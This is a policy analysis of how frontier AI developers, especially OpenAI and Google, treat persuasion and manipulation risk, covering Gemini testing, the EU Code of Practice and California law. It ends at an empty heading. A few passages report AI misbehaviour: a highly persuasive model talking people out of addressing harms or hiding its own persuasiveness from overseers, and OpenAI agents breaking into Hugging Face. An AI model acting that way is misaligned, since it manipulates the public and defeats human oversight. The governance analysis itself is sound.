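Google has shown that a developer can test a model's effect on real people as part of a release decision. It tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro this way during development, seven months after OpenAI stopped committing to any persuasion test. The study is not especially large compared with academic studies of AI persuasion, and Google says it has released the materials needed to repeat it.

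A single study may not show how a model would perform in other countries or on other subjects. In the larger research, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. The 610 participants in the study behind the Gemini 3 Pro decision all lived in the UK. For a dependable answer, a developer would need to test in several countries and on several subjects, which takes more time and money than most releases allow.

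Google doesn't run the full assessment on every model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* relies on an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The framework allows this when a new version has no important new abilities, which Google judges partly from general benchmarks. This approach is sensible for biology or cybersecurity, where a model that is no better at science or coding is unlikely to be much more dangerous. It is riskier for manipulation, because 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that later training alone can make a model noticeably more persuasive, and a general benchmark might not detect this change.

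A manipulation threshold doesn't guarantee that a company's models behave better. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures how often models try to persuade people when asked to argue for extreme or harmful positions. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus all did so almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse, although Google was the only one of the three companies that had added manipulation to its framework. This does not contradict Google's safety reports, because its threshold concerns how well a model manipulates, not how willingly.

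### Frameworks that leave manipulation out

METR's December 2025 comparison lists frameworks from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Google. The first five companies had no capability threshold for manipulation in the versions they published in 2025, though some may have revised them since.

Anthropic came closest to explaining its choice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about, even though it had published its own persuasion experiment in 2024. Anthropic's reason is easier to accept than OpenAI's because better research could remove the objection, and Google's studies have begun to do that.

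Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not manipulation. OpenAI partly based its own criteria on this framework, and the two sets are very similar. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic in scale, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI replaced "catastrophic" with its own definition of severe harm. It also made measurability a separate criterion, whereas Meta's plausibility criterion includes a causal path that testers can simulate.

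Meta used these criteria to decide what to include in a new document, whereas OpenAI also used them to decide what to remove from an existing one. The last criterion in particular suits sudden disasters like an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and few harms that work by gradually changing people's minds are likely to meet it. A company that adopts criteria like these has largely excluded persuasion before it looks at any evidence.

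Microsoft and Amazon both track weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft adds advanced autonomy, and Amazon adds automated AI research. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, organises its framework around loss of control over AI and malicious use, such as weapons and cyberattacks. None of the three appears to argue specifically against including manipulation.

### Removing a risk and never including it

For someone worried about being manipulated today, it makes little difference whether a company removed manipulation from its framework or never included it, because either way the framework requires no test or release gate for it. On current protection alone, OpenAI is in the same position as Amazon, and arguably a better one, because its Model Spec has detailed rules on political manipulation.

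The difference between removing a risk and never including it matters more for judging a company's promises. In 2023, OpenAI said publicly that persuasion could be catastrophic, built tests for it and said it would hold back a model that scored too high. Amazon made no such statement, so it has no change to explain. Removing persuasion also ended a series of published results that let outsiders compare each OpenAI model with the last.

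If a company gets more criticism for dropping a risk than for never mentioning it, though, its safest course is to promise as little as possible. Google's "exploratory" label is one way to avoid this, because it lets the company make a commitment while warning that it may change. OpenAI had also left itself room for revision by calling its thresholds speculative in 2023, so it could have rewritten the persuasion levels instead of deleting them.

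### What the disagreement proves

Enough frameworks leave out manipulation that OpenAI's position is common among large developers. This is weak evidence that the position is right, because the companies borrow from one another's documents and all have the same commercial reasons to avoid release conditions tied to a skill that makes their products better at writing and conversation.

Google's example undermines any claim that persuasion is impossible to test before release, but it doesn't show that persuasion is dangerous enough to track. Google's results were well short of its alert threshold, and there are no reports that the new level has delayed a Gemini release. Adding a threshold that no current model approaches puts little burden on a company, and OpenAI lost little immediate protection by removing one. The two companies mainly disagree about whether to prepare for a much more persuasive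 model and whether damage to a democracy counts as severe harm.

Google may also have had reasons unrelated to the evidence. It added manipulation two months after the EU published a code of practice that names the same risk. OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

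## Did EU law bring manipulation back into OpenAI's commitments?

On 10 July 2025, less than three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess if they make the most advanced models. OpenAI signed, and manipulation now appears in its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian rules.

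Manipulation is therefore back among OpenAI's commitments. But OpenAI has published much less about it than about the other three risks, and it is doubtful that its published approach would satisfy the Code.

### A voluntary code backed by a law

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. These providers must assess and reduce the risks their models pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

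The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which could take up to three years to write. Until then, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies that detail. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025). Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the rules on severe risks.

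In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that it and the AI Board have accepted as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

A company can withdraw its signature from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It would still have to obey the AI Act and would need another way to show that it does. The Code is therefore weaker than a law, but it is stronger than a company's own framework because OpenAI can't rewrite the Code.

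Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Of these signatories, only Google had a manipulation threshold in its framework in 2025, so most of them took on a new commitment by signing.

### Manipulation in the drafts

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk that providers had to base their assessments on, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. One was large-scale persuasion and manipulation, which another law firm, Perkins Coie, summarised as a risk to democratic values and human rights from mass disinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge". This broad category was closer to OpenAI's old idea of persuasion than to a narrow test of what one model can do in a conversation.

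The second draft split the list into risks that providers had to assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, published in March 2025, kept the split and gave the optional group an even weaker name.

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). Most of the signatories were current or former members of the European Parliament, from parties of the left, centre and right. They warned that the companies behind the most influential models might adopt more extreme political positions or make foreign interference and election manipulation easier, and asked the Commission to reject the Code if necessary.

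They made the legal argument that the drafters had confused which models the Act covers with which risks a provider must assess. The Act uses a model's abilities to decide whether it is covered. Once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, whether or not the risk comes from those unusual abilities. The drafters had some support in the text, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The letter quoted only the later part of the definition, which lists the kinds of harm.

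The drafters also argued that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, disputed this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out, for example, that the risk assessments in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only develops models would escape them. OpenAI gave a similar reason a month later when it moved persuasion to its other policies, and the same objection applies, because those policies are a good substitute only if they cover the same conduct.

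Fortune reported the politicians' complaint alongside OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025. The two changes look similar, but the third draft seems to have kept manipulation itself compulsory and made wider damage to democracy optional, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion altogether. An example framework by METR, drawn mainly from that draft, lists harmful manipulation as one of four known risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

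The final Code partly met the objections. Signatories must now consider a broad range of possible risks, including risks to democratic processes and from false content, and work out which are systemic. An appendix still singles out four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the broader requirement, but their statement that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks is not quite right.

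A signatory therefore can't leave manipulation out by arguing that the danger isn't specific to the most advanced models. A company might otherwise have made this argument, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a small model with the right training can be about as persuasive as a much larger one.

### What a signatory has to do about manipulation

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as helping someone carry out a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large numbers of people or at individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. The definition mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights and doesn't require deaths or financial losses, so a manipulated election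 could count in its own right. It could not under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The Code then requires roughly the same sequence for each of the four risks.

A company starts by writing scenarios of how the harm could happen. For manipulation, a scenario might describe a foreign government using a model to hold private conversations with undecided voters. The company also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research papers, records of past incidents and interviews with experts.

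Next, it has to test the model with methods that are at least "state of the art". Testers should try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as one way to do this. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned versions, but a signatory's testers may have to do so if propagandists would plausibly train the model further. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

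The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company then compares the estimate with criteria it set in advance and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market, or withdraw it if people are already using it. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

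The Code therefore contains a pre-release test, a threshold and a release gate for manipulation. For persuasion, OpenAI's beta framework had all three and version 2 has none. The weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds and decides what is acceptable, so a company could set its manipulation threshold too high for any model to reach.

### Whether a company can go without risk tiers

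The Code calls these thresholds systemic risk tiers. A company must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A company may use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but only if the risk is not one of the four named in the appendix. Manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory can't avoid tiers by arguing that manipulation is hard to divide into levels.

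The four persuasion levels in OpenAI's beta framework were already tiers of a sort, but they would need some work to satisfy the Code, because a level such as "country-wide change agent" is hard to measure. A better tier might compare a model with expert humans. For example, a company could set its next tier at twice the effect that elite debaters had in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. That tier would be measurable, and the models in those experiments had not reached it.

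In August, after the final Code came out, METR (2025) published an example framework that also commits its hypothetical developer to tiers for each risk, including manipulation. METR evidently read the Code as requiring tiers, though the example doesn't show that good ones are easy to write.

### What OpenAI published in May 2026

OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that California law requires and, in the EU, as a public summary of a fuller safety framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. The Preparedness Framework no longer covered manipulation, so the new document could not draw on it for that risk.

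The new framework lists the same four risks as the Code. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. This is close to the Code's wording but narrower. It omits high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting and long conversations, and it covers beliefs only where it mentions public opinion. OpenAI's investigators are best placed to find coordinated campaigns, and would find it much harder to notice a private conversation that changes somebody's mind.

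The section on tiers shows most clearly how manipulation differs from the other risks. It lists three tiers, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but has only a short paragraph on harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is a new area of systemic risk, and says the risks may be best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

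| Step | What the Code requires for manipulation | What OpenAI has published on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | An appropriate number, in appropriate detail | A general commitment to write scenarios, and examples such as election interference |
| Testing before release | State-of-the-art evaluations | A view that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better |
| Estimate of likelihood and severity | Required, in numbers or words | OpenAI is in the "early stages" of an approach; it makes estimates for the other three risks |
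| Tiers | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | None |
| Release decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | A general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk, but no criterion specific to manipulation |
| Outside testers | Required, with limited exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input on any of its risks |
| Monitoring after release | Required as well as testing | OpenAI's preferred method |

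OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory but published them, so that label does not explain the missing tiers. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory too, but it has tested models against that threshold with human participants.

OpenAI's claim that manipulation is a new risk area is also odd, because the company described the danger in detail in 2023 and was rating its models for persuasion in 2024. Manipulation may be new only as a legal category. If OpenAI's understanding of it is at an early stage in 2026, one reason may be that the company stopped requiring persuasion tests.

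OpenAI's preference for monitoring is more reasonable. The company can see in its records how people use a model over weeks, whereas before release it can only guess at this from tests. But monitoring finds a problem after it has started, so it can't keep a dangerously persuasive model off the market. OpenAI has a general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk, but it can't apply that rule to manipulation if it doesn't estimate how persuasive a model is.

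### What remains open to interpretation

The published document does not prove that OpenAI is breaking the Code. Companies have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive information from the summary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full, unredacted framework, so OpenAI could have given it detailed manipulation tiers that the public has never seen.

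In the paragraph on manipulation, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although no tier appears on the page. The phrase might be careless drafting, or it might refer to a tier in the fuller document. But OpenAI says it currently estimates severity and probability for the other three risks, and it would probably do the same for manipulation if it had a working tier for it.

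The Code's general principles could support either side. Signatories recognise that scrutiny of a risk should be proportionate to its size, so OpenAI could argue that current models pose too little danger of mass manipulation to justify large studies. Signatories also recognise that companies may find better and more efficient methods, which should then count in their favour. But OpenAI would have to demonstrate that its alternative is at least as safe, and it has not published evidence that monitoring works better than testing. The Code also includes the precautionary principle, which weakens OpenAI's case because it is meant particularly for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely.

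It is also unclear what counts as state of the art in testing for manipulation. The Code does not prescribe a particular experiment, so OpenAI would not have to copy Google's studies or recruit thousands of people for every release. But it would be hard to argue that running no test meets the standard.

Companies can avoid some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and any model released before the Code can potentially serve as the reference. OpenAI might compare a new model with GPT-4.5 and conclude that it needn't bring in outside testers. It would still have to run some test of manipulation to show that the exemption applied, because the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk.

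It seems fairly clear from the text that a signatory must have tiers for manipulation, and that monitoring after release must accompany testing, not replace it. The main uncertainty is what OpenAI has done in private.

### The taskforce and the AI Office

The companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs, according to the newsletter edition *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce is meant to help them apply the Code consistently, and it is the most obvious place to settle what the rules on manipulation mean in practice.

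The third meeting, on 27 March 2026, discussed manipulation. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and forecast when models might reach more dangerous levels. One idea was to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. The Code requires companies to make such forecasts only for risks that have tiers, so a company without manipulation tiers would not have to forecast manipulation.

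Scenarios are the first step in the Code's sequence, so it is a little surprising that the companies were still discussing how to identify them eight months after the Code appeared. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that the area is immature. Two months after the meeting, OpenAI published its framework with no tier for manipulation.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office explained how information on a model's use after release can support risk assessment and "complement pre-deployment evaluations". The office partly agrees with OpenAI, since it also values evidence from actual use. But OpenAI proposes monitoring instead of evaluation, while the office described it as an addition to it.

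The office also discussed clauses that let a company relax its approach when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model, and stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Developers would be tempted to use such a clause for manipulation risks, because cheap models can already be quite persuasive and a developer could nearly always point to a rival's model.

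These meetings became more important on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers took full effect. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate models directly, require changes and impose fines. For the year before August 2026, signatories had a grace period for new models, and the office had promised to be more lenient with them when considering proceedings and fines.

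There is no public sign so far of enforcement action over manipulation, against OpenAI or anyone else. The lack of visible action is weak evidence that the office is satisfied, since its powers are new and regulators often begin with private questions. The office may also be more concerned about cybersecurity at the moment, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The office can see information that the public can't. Before or at release, a signatory must give it a report on each model with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the report should notice if OpenAI has run no manipulation tests. Torchio and Goodgeri point out that the full report may arrive only when the model goes on sale, which can be too late to prevent harm, and that the office needs more technical staff to enforce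 the rules effectively.

### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) offers much less protection against manipulation. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which, in OpenAI's summary, includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

The harm thresholds are far lower than in the Preparedness Framework, so they might seem to cover persuasion, because a fraud costing $1 billion is much easier to imagine than one costing $200 billion.

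The condition of a single incident is harder to meet, because most persuasion causes harm through many separate conversations. If a million people each lost $1,000 to different scams over a year, it would be hard to call this one incident, even if the same model wrote every message. The case most likely to qualify is probably a model that defrauds people on its own. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, so it could cover persuasion used to steal.

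Election interference would not meet California's thresholds unless it led to deaths or large losses. The EU's Code brought political manipulation back into OpenAI's commitments through its reference to democratic processes.

California's law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI repeats this duty in the Frontier Governance Framework and adds that it will take material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. If OpenAI removed manipulation from the framework, it would have to explain the decision in public. It is uncertain whether an explanation as brief as the one it gave for removing persuasion in April 2025 would satisfy the law.

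OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the law. It could therefore argue that the duty to publish a justification does not apply if it moves another risk out of the Preparedness Framework, as long as the Frontier Governance Framework stays the same. For manipulation, the EU Code is the firmer restraint, because OpenAI could not drop any of the four named risks and still comply, whatever its justification.

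## When is it legitimate to move a risk to a lighter policy?

OpenAI now has legal duties on manipulation in Europe, but they don't settle whether it was right to move persuasion out of its framework in 2025, because a developer can move a risk for a bad reason and still comply with the law. The change divided safety experts at the time, and most of their arguments would also apply to other risks a company might want to move.

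### The case for moving persuasion

Applying a safety framework takes a lot of staff time. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever, which leaves less time for the work on each Tracked Category. When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a team also checking every model for a dozen milder dangers might have responded more slowly.

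This is a good argument for a short list, but OpenAI's list grew in April 2025, from four categories in the beta framework to eight areas in Version 2. OpenAI tracks three of these areas and researches the other five, and persuasion is the only one of the original four that is missing. A shortage of time could explain why OpenAI stopped testing every model for persuasion, but not why the Safety Advisory Group couldn't review the subject occasionally.

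Persuasion is also a vague category. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted critics of the change but also reported the views of a safety researcher who defended it because he considered persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. "Ambivalent" is fair, because persuasion can also do good. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

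When OpenAI found that model autonomy combined several dangers, though, it split the category into parts and kept them all. It could have done the same with persuasion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, agreed with the removal in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), but he distinguished between two concerns that a split would have kept separate. He was not very worried about models changing people's views, which he thought OpenAI had focused on, but he was somewhat worried about their capacity for manipulation and deception.

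Defenders can also argue that the harm depends less on the model than on who uses it and how many people they reach. A release gate acts only on the model, while OpenAI's investigators can act on the accounts and fake websites behind a campaign. Stein-Perlman similarly thought that small cases of biological and cyber misuse would probably come to light before large ones, and that a developer could then withdraw a model it offers only through its own service. This approach might seem to suit persuasion even better, since a society can recover more easily from a few thousand misled voters than from a released pathogen.

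However, the approach depends on someone noticing the small cases. A hospital knows when a cyberattack has shut down its computers, but people who have been manipulated usually don't know it. Harm from biological weapons also depends on who has the model and what laboratory they can use, but OpenAI still tracks that risk.

Society has to provide much of the remedy, as even Zvi Mowshowitz, a sharp critic of the removal, accepts. Schools can teach children about manipulation, and election officials can correct false claims about voting. But if these institutions have to do more of the work, they need more information from developers about how persuasive the models are becoming, and published test results were one of their few sources.

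Finally, the Medium rating had never required OpenAI to add a safeguard, but removing it still took away a way to track rising risk. In the beta framework, OpenAI wrote that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". A series of Medium ratings, each with its test scores, would have shown whether models were moving towards High.

### The case against

Mowshowitz based much of his argument on the beta framework's Critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He argued that society could not deal with such a model, even if people knew it was coming. He also thought OpenAI should not leave the High level to others, though he agreed that work on Medium-level persuasion belonged elsewhere.

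He accepted part of OpenAI's reasoning about harms that can be undone. He wrote that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. But a very persuasive model could talk people out of dealing with the harm. It could also convince them, or other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive. He expected this problem to begin well below the Critical level.

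The best reply is that no such model exists, and a company can't guard against every power a future model might have. OpenAI could bring the category back if models became much more persuasive. This is a reasonable defence of removing the release gate, since it blocked none of the models OpenAI rated. It is a weaker defence of ending the required tests, because OpenAI would need something like them to know when to bring the gate back. Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

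Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them.

OpenAI's other decisions partly address her concern. In the same revision, it kept biology and cybersecurity in the framework, although it expected its models to become capable of severe harm in those areas soon. If OpenAI wanted to drop every risk that its models were close to posing, it would have dropped those too.

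Persuasion fits her description better. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium partly because it did not outperform top human writers, but in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models outperformed champion debaters. If OpenAI had kept the category and judged its newer models by the same standard, it might have had to rate one of them High and hold it back. The comparison is imperfect because those experiments tested conversation rather than written arguments. Nothing shows that OpenAI removed the category to avoid such a rating.

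Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context. She said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

The old category did little to protect these groups in particular. Its levels described effects on a whole country or on "almost anyone", so a model could have been very dangerous for lonely teenagers and still scored Medium. Rules on how a model treats its users, such as those OpenAI later wrote on emotional reliance, probably protect children better than the old release gate would have.

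Her point about authoritarian states is harder to answer. When a campaign misleads people in an open society, journalists can expose it, opponents can argue back and voters can change their minds. These remedies may not exist in a country where the government owns the newspapers, and the government may be running the campaign. The same persuasive model could cause a harm that people can undo in Denmark but not in Belarus. OpenAI's criteria include whether a remedy is feasible, but don't specify where it has to be feasible.

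### Harms that build up slowly

People can lose trust in the news gradually, without any single dramatic event. Harms like this are hard to fit into a framework designed around catastrophes.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted sudden catastrophes caused by extremely powerful AI with "accumulative" ones, in which several smaller harms compound over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the dangers of incremental AI development, quotes Kasirzadeh's description of a "boiling frog scenario", in which gradual damage leaves society so weak that a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a slow decline may still depend on choices people make in the near term.

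*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday use of AI. Influence could build up as people repeat similar conversations, as earlier exchanges shape later ones, and as the responses of users and AI systems feed back into each other. Harm could result even if no single event clearly broke a requirement. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario, not as evidence that every system works this way.

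OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, excludes most gradual harms while a company can still prevent them. Suppose that people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day become slightly less willing each month to believe anything they read elsewhere. After one month, the harm is small and easy to reverse, so it does not meet the criterion, and the same is true after two. After ten years, the harm might be irremediable and meet the criterion, but a test before release would then be too late to prevent it.

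OpenAI could avoid this problem by judging the expected end state in advance, which the wording of the criterion seems to allow. Staff would then need a threat model that connects the end state to a particular model's abilities. That threat model would be very hard to write for a harm with many causes.

A defender of the removal could reply that a release gate would not stop such a harm. Each new chatbot might add almost nothing to it, and if OpenAI held one back, people would keep talking to the others. A fixed threshold can catch a slow rise in how persuasive models are, because staff compare every model with the same standard, but it can't catch damage that builds up while the models stay the same. Detecting that would require following the same people for years.

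This reply is probably right about the gate, but it sets a demanding standard for whichever policy takes over. None of the three policies OpenAI named commits it to measuring whether regular users' beliefs drift. It is also uncertain how much they would drift, because researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

### How much a framework should cover

Persuasion is one of many risks outside OpenAI's framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares version 2 of the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 groups. OpenAI asks for testing of some risks in three of the groups and for research in another three. It may run tests in the remaining 18, but it does not ask for any in the framework. Coggins and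 colleagues concluded that OpenAI should test for many more risks.

They also argued, correctly, that a danger doesn't have to be measurable, net new or instantaneous to cause severe harm. Failing one of those criteria is therefore a reason to look for a better policy for the risk, not to stop worrying about it.

The number of risk groups the framework doesn't cover is a weaker argument. The catalogue includes environmental harm, unequal performance across social groups, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. A company that needed a threshold and a release gate for each group would have much less time to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many things outside the framework, including fairness, hallucinations and deception in o3 and o4-mini, but they add that risks outside the framework don't get the specific safeguard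 guidelines that tracked risks do.

Their catalogue gives some support to the claim that persuasion is amorphous. Parts of persuasion fall under influence at scale, parts under fraud and targeted manipulation, and arguably parts under the loss of human agency. They also say that persuasive abilities like o1's have allegedly contributed to deaths, citing news coverage that includes a report on a teenager's suicide. That is a very serious concern, but OpenAI's persuasion tests did not measure how a model affects a vulnerable person over months of conversation, so keeping the tests might not have helped.

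A developer could ask what a release gate would add for each risk, instead of counting risks. A gate is most useful if the harm would be hard to notice or undo after release, and if holding back one company's model would substantially reduce the danger. Biological weapons are a strong case on both counts, while unequal performance is a weak one because a company can usually measure and correct it after release. Persuasion is somewhere in between with current models, since cheaper models can do much of the same work. The case for a gate would be very strong if a model reached the old Critical level for persuasion.

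A framework can also improve overall while treating one risk badly. Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better" than the beta, though "totally inadequate". He thought it explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally. He also preferred its approach to misuse. Under the beta, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards in place, but a model that refuses a direct question may still answer a disguised one.

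*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frontier safety frameworks commitment by commitment. Of 42 material changes between OpenAI's beta and version 2, 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, two strengthened one and ten added something new. The exact numbers are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The count is also compatible with Stein-Perlman's judgement, because it counts a minor reporting duty the same as a new safeguard against misaligned models.

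### Three conditions for a legitimate move

The arguments on both sides suggest three conditions:

- The reason for moving the risk applies equally to the other risks in the framework.
- The new policy does the job that the old commitment did, or the developer shows that the job is unnecessary.
- The risk can return to the framework if the evidence changes.

The condition on equal reasons rules out reasons that would also remove risks the developer keeps. If persuasion should be removed because it is hard to measure, AI self-improvement arguably should be too. But a developer can move a risk for a poor reason without doing harm. A company could, for example, move fraud out of its framework because fraud is "too vague" and keep an equally vague category, but give fraud to a new department that tests every model more thoroughly than before.

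Consistency is therefore essential only when the new policy does less than the old one. The public then has to rely on the developer's reason for doing less, and a reason the developer ignores elsewhere is probably not the real one. A developer can still treat two similar risks differently if it explains why, for example that one could do far more harm in the worst case.

To meet the second condition, a developer has to be clear about what the old commitment did. OpenAI's commitment on persuasion provided early warning of more persuasive models, a release gate and a public record of results. A new policy could provide these in other ways. For example, a company might release a model to a small share of its users, measure how far it changes their opinions, and expand access only if the effect is small. This would provide a warning and a gate without a laboratory test.

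If the developer claims instead that the job is unnecessary, it should have to show this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) usefully proposes that a company excluding a risk should cite academic literature or scientific consensus, publish its own threat modelling, or name outside experts who validated the decision. The paper criticised one framework for excluding persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood", arguing that poor understanding is a reason for better modelling. When OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, it cited no literature or consensus, published no threat modelling to support the claim, and named no outside experts who had validated it.

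Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for the second condition. Testing for nuclear risk was necessary, and making the risk a Research Category does not fully replace the old commitment. The move still seems defensible, because OpenAI could not study the risk properly without classified information, and it said so. A developer should be allowed to give up a job it can't do, provided it admits the gap and helps somebody who can fill it, but it should not describe the result as equivalent protection.

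The third condition matters because a risk that grows with the abilities of AI models, such as persuasion, is unlikely to have gone for good. In version 2, OpenAI says it will review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns significant new information, so it could bring persuasion back. But the framework assigns nobody to look for that information on persuasion, and evidence about elections would not count as evidence of severe harm under the current definition. A developer would make a return more realistic by announcing in advance what test result would reopen the question.

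It also matters when a risk returns to the framework. The beta had a process for finding dangers that nobody had yet identified ("unknown unknowns"), which version 2 dropped. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only after a danger became known. Stein-Perlman welcomed the change because he thought the process had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

OpenAI's later record partly supports Mowshowitz's worry about waiting. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical while it was still rewriting the framework. A general expectation that a company will revise its rules in time is a weak substitute for a specific trigger.

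### When a developer moves a risk and then neglects it

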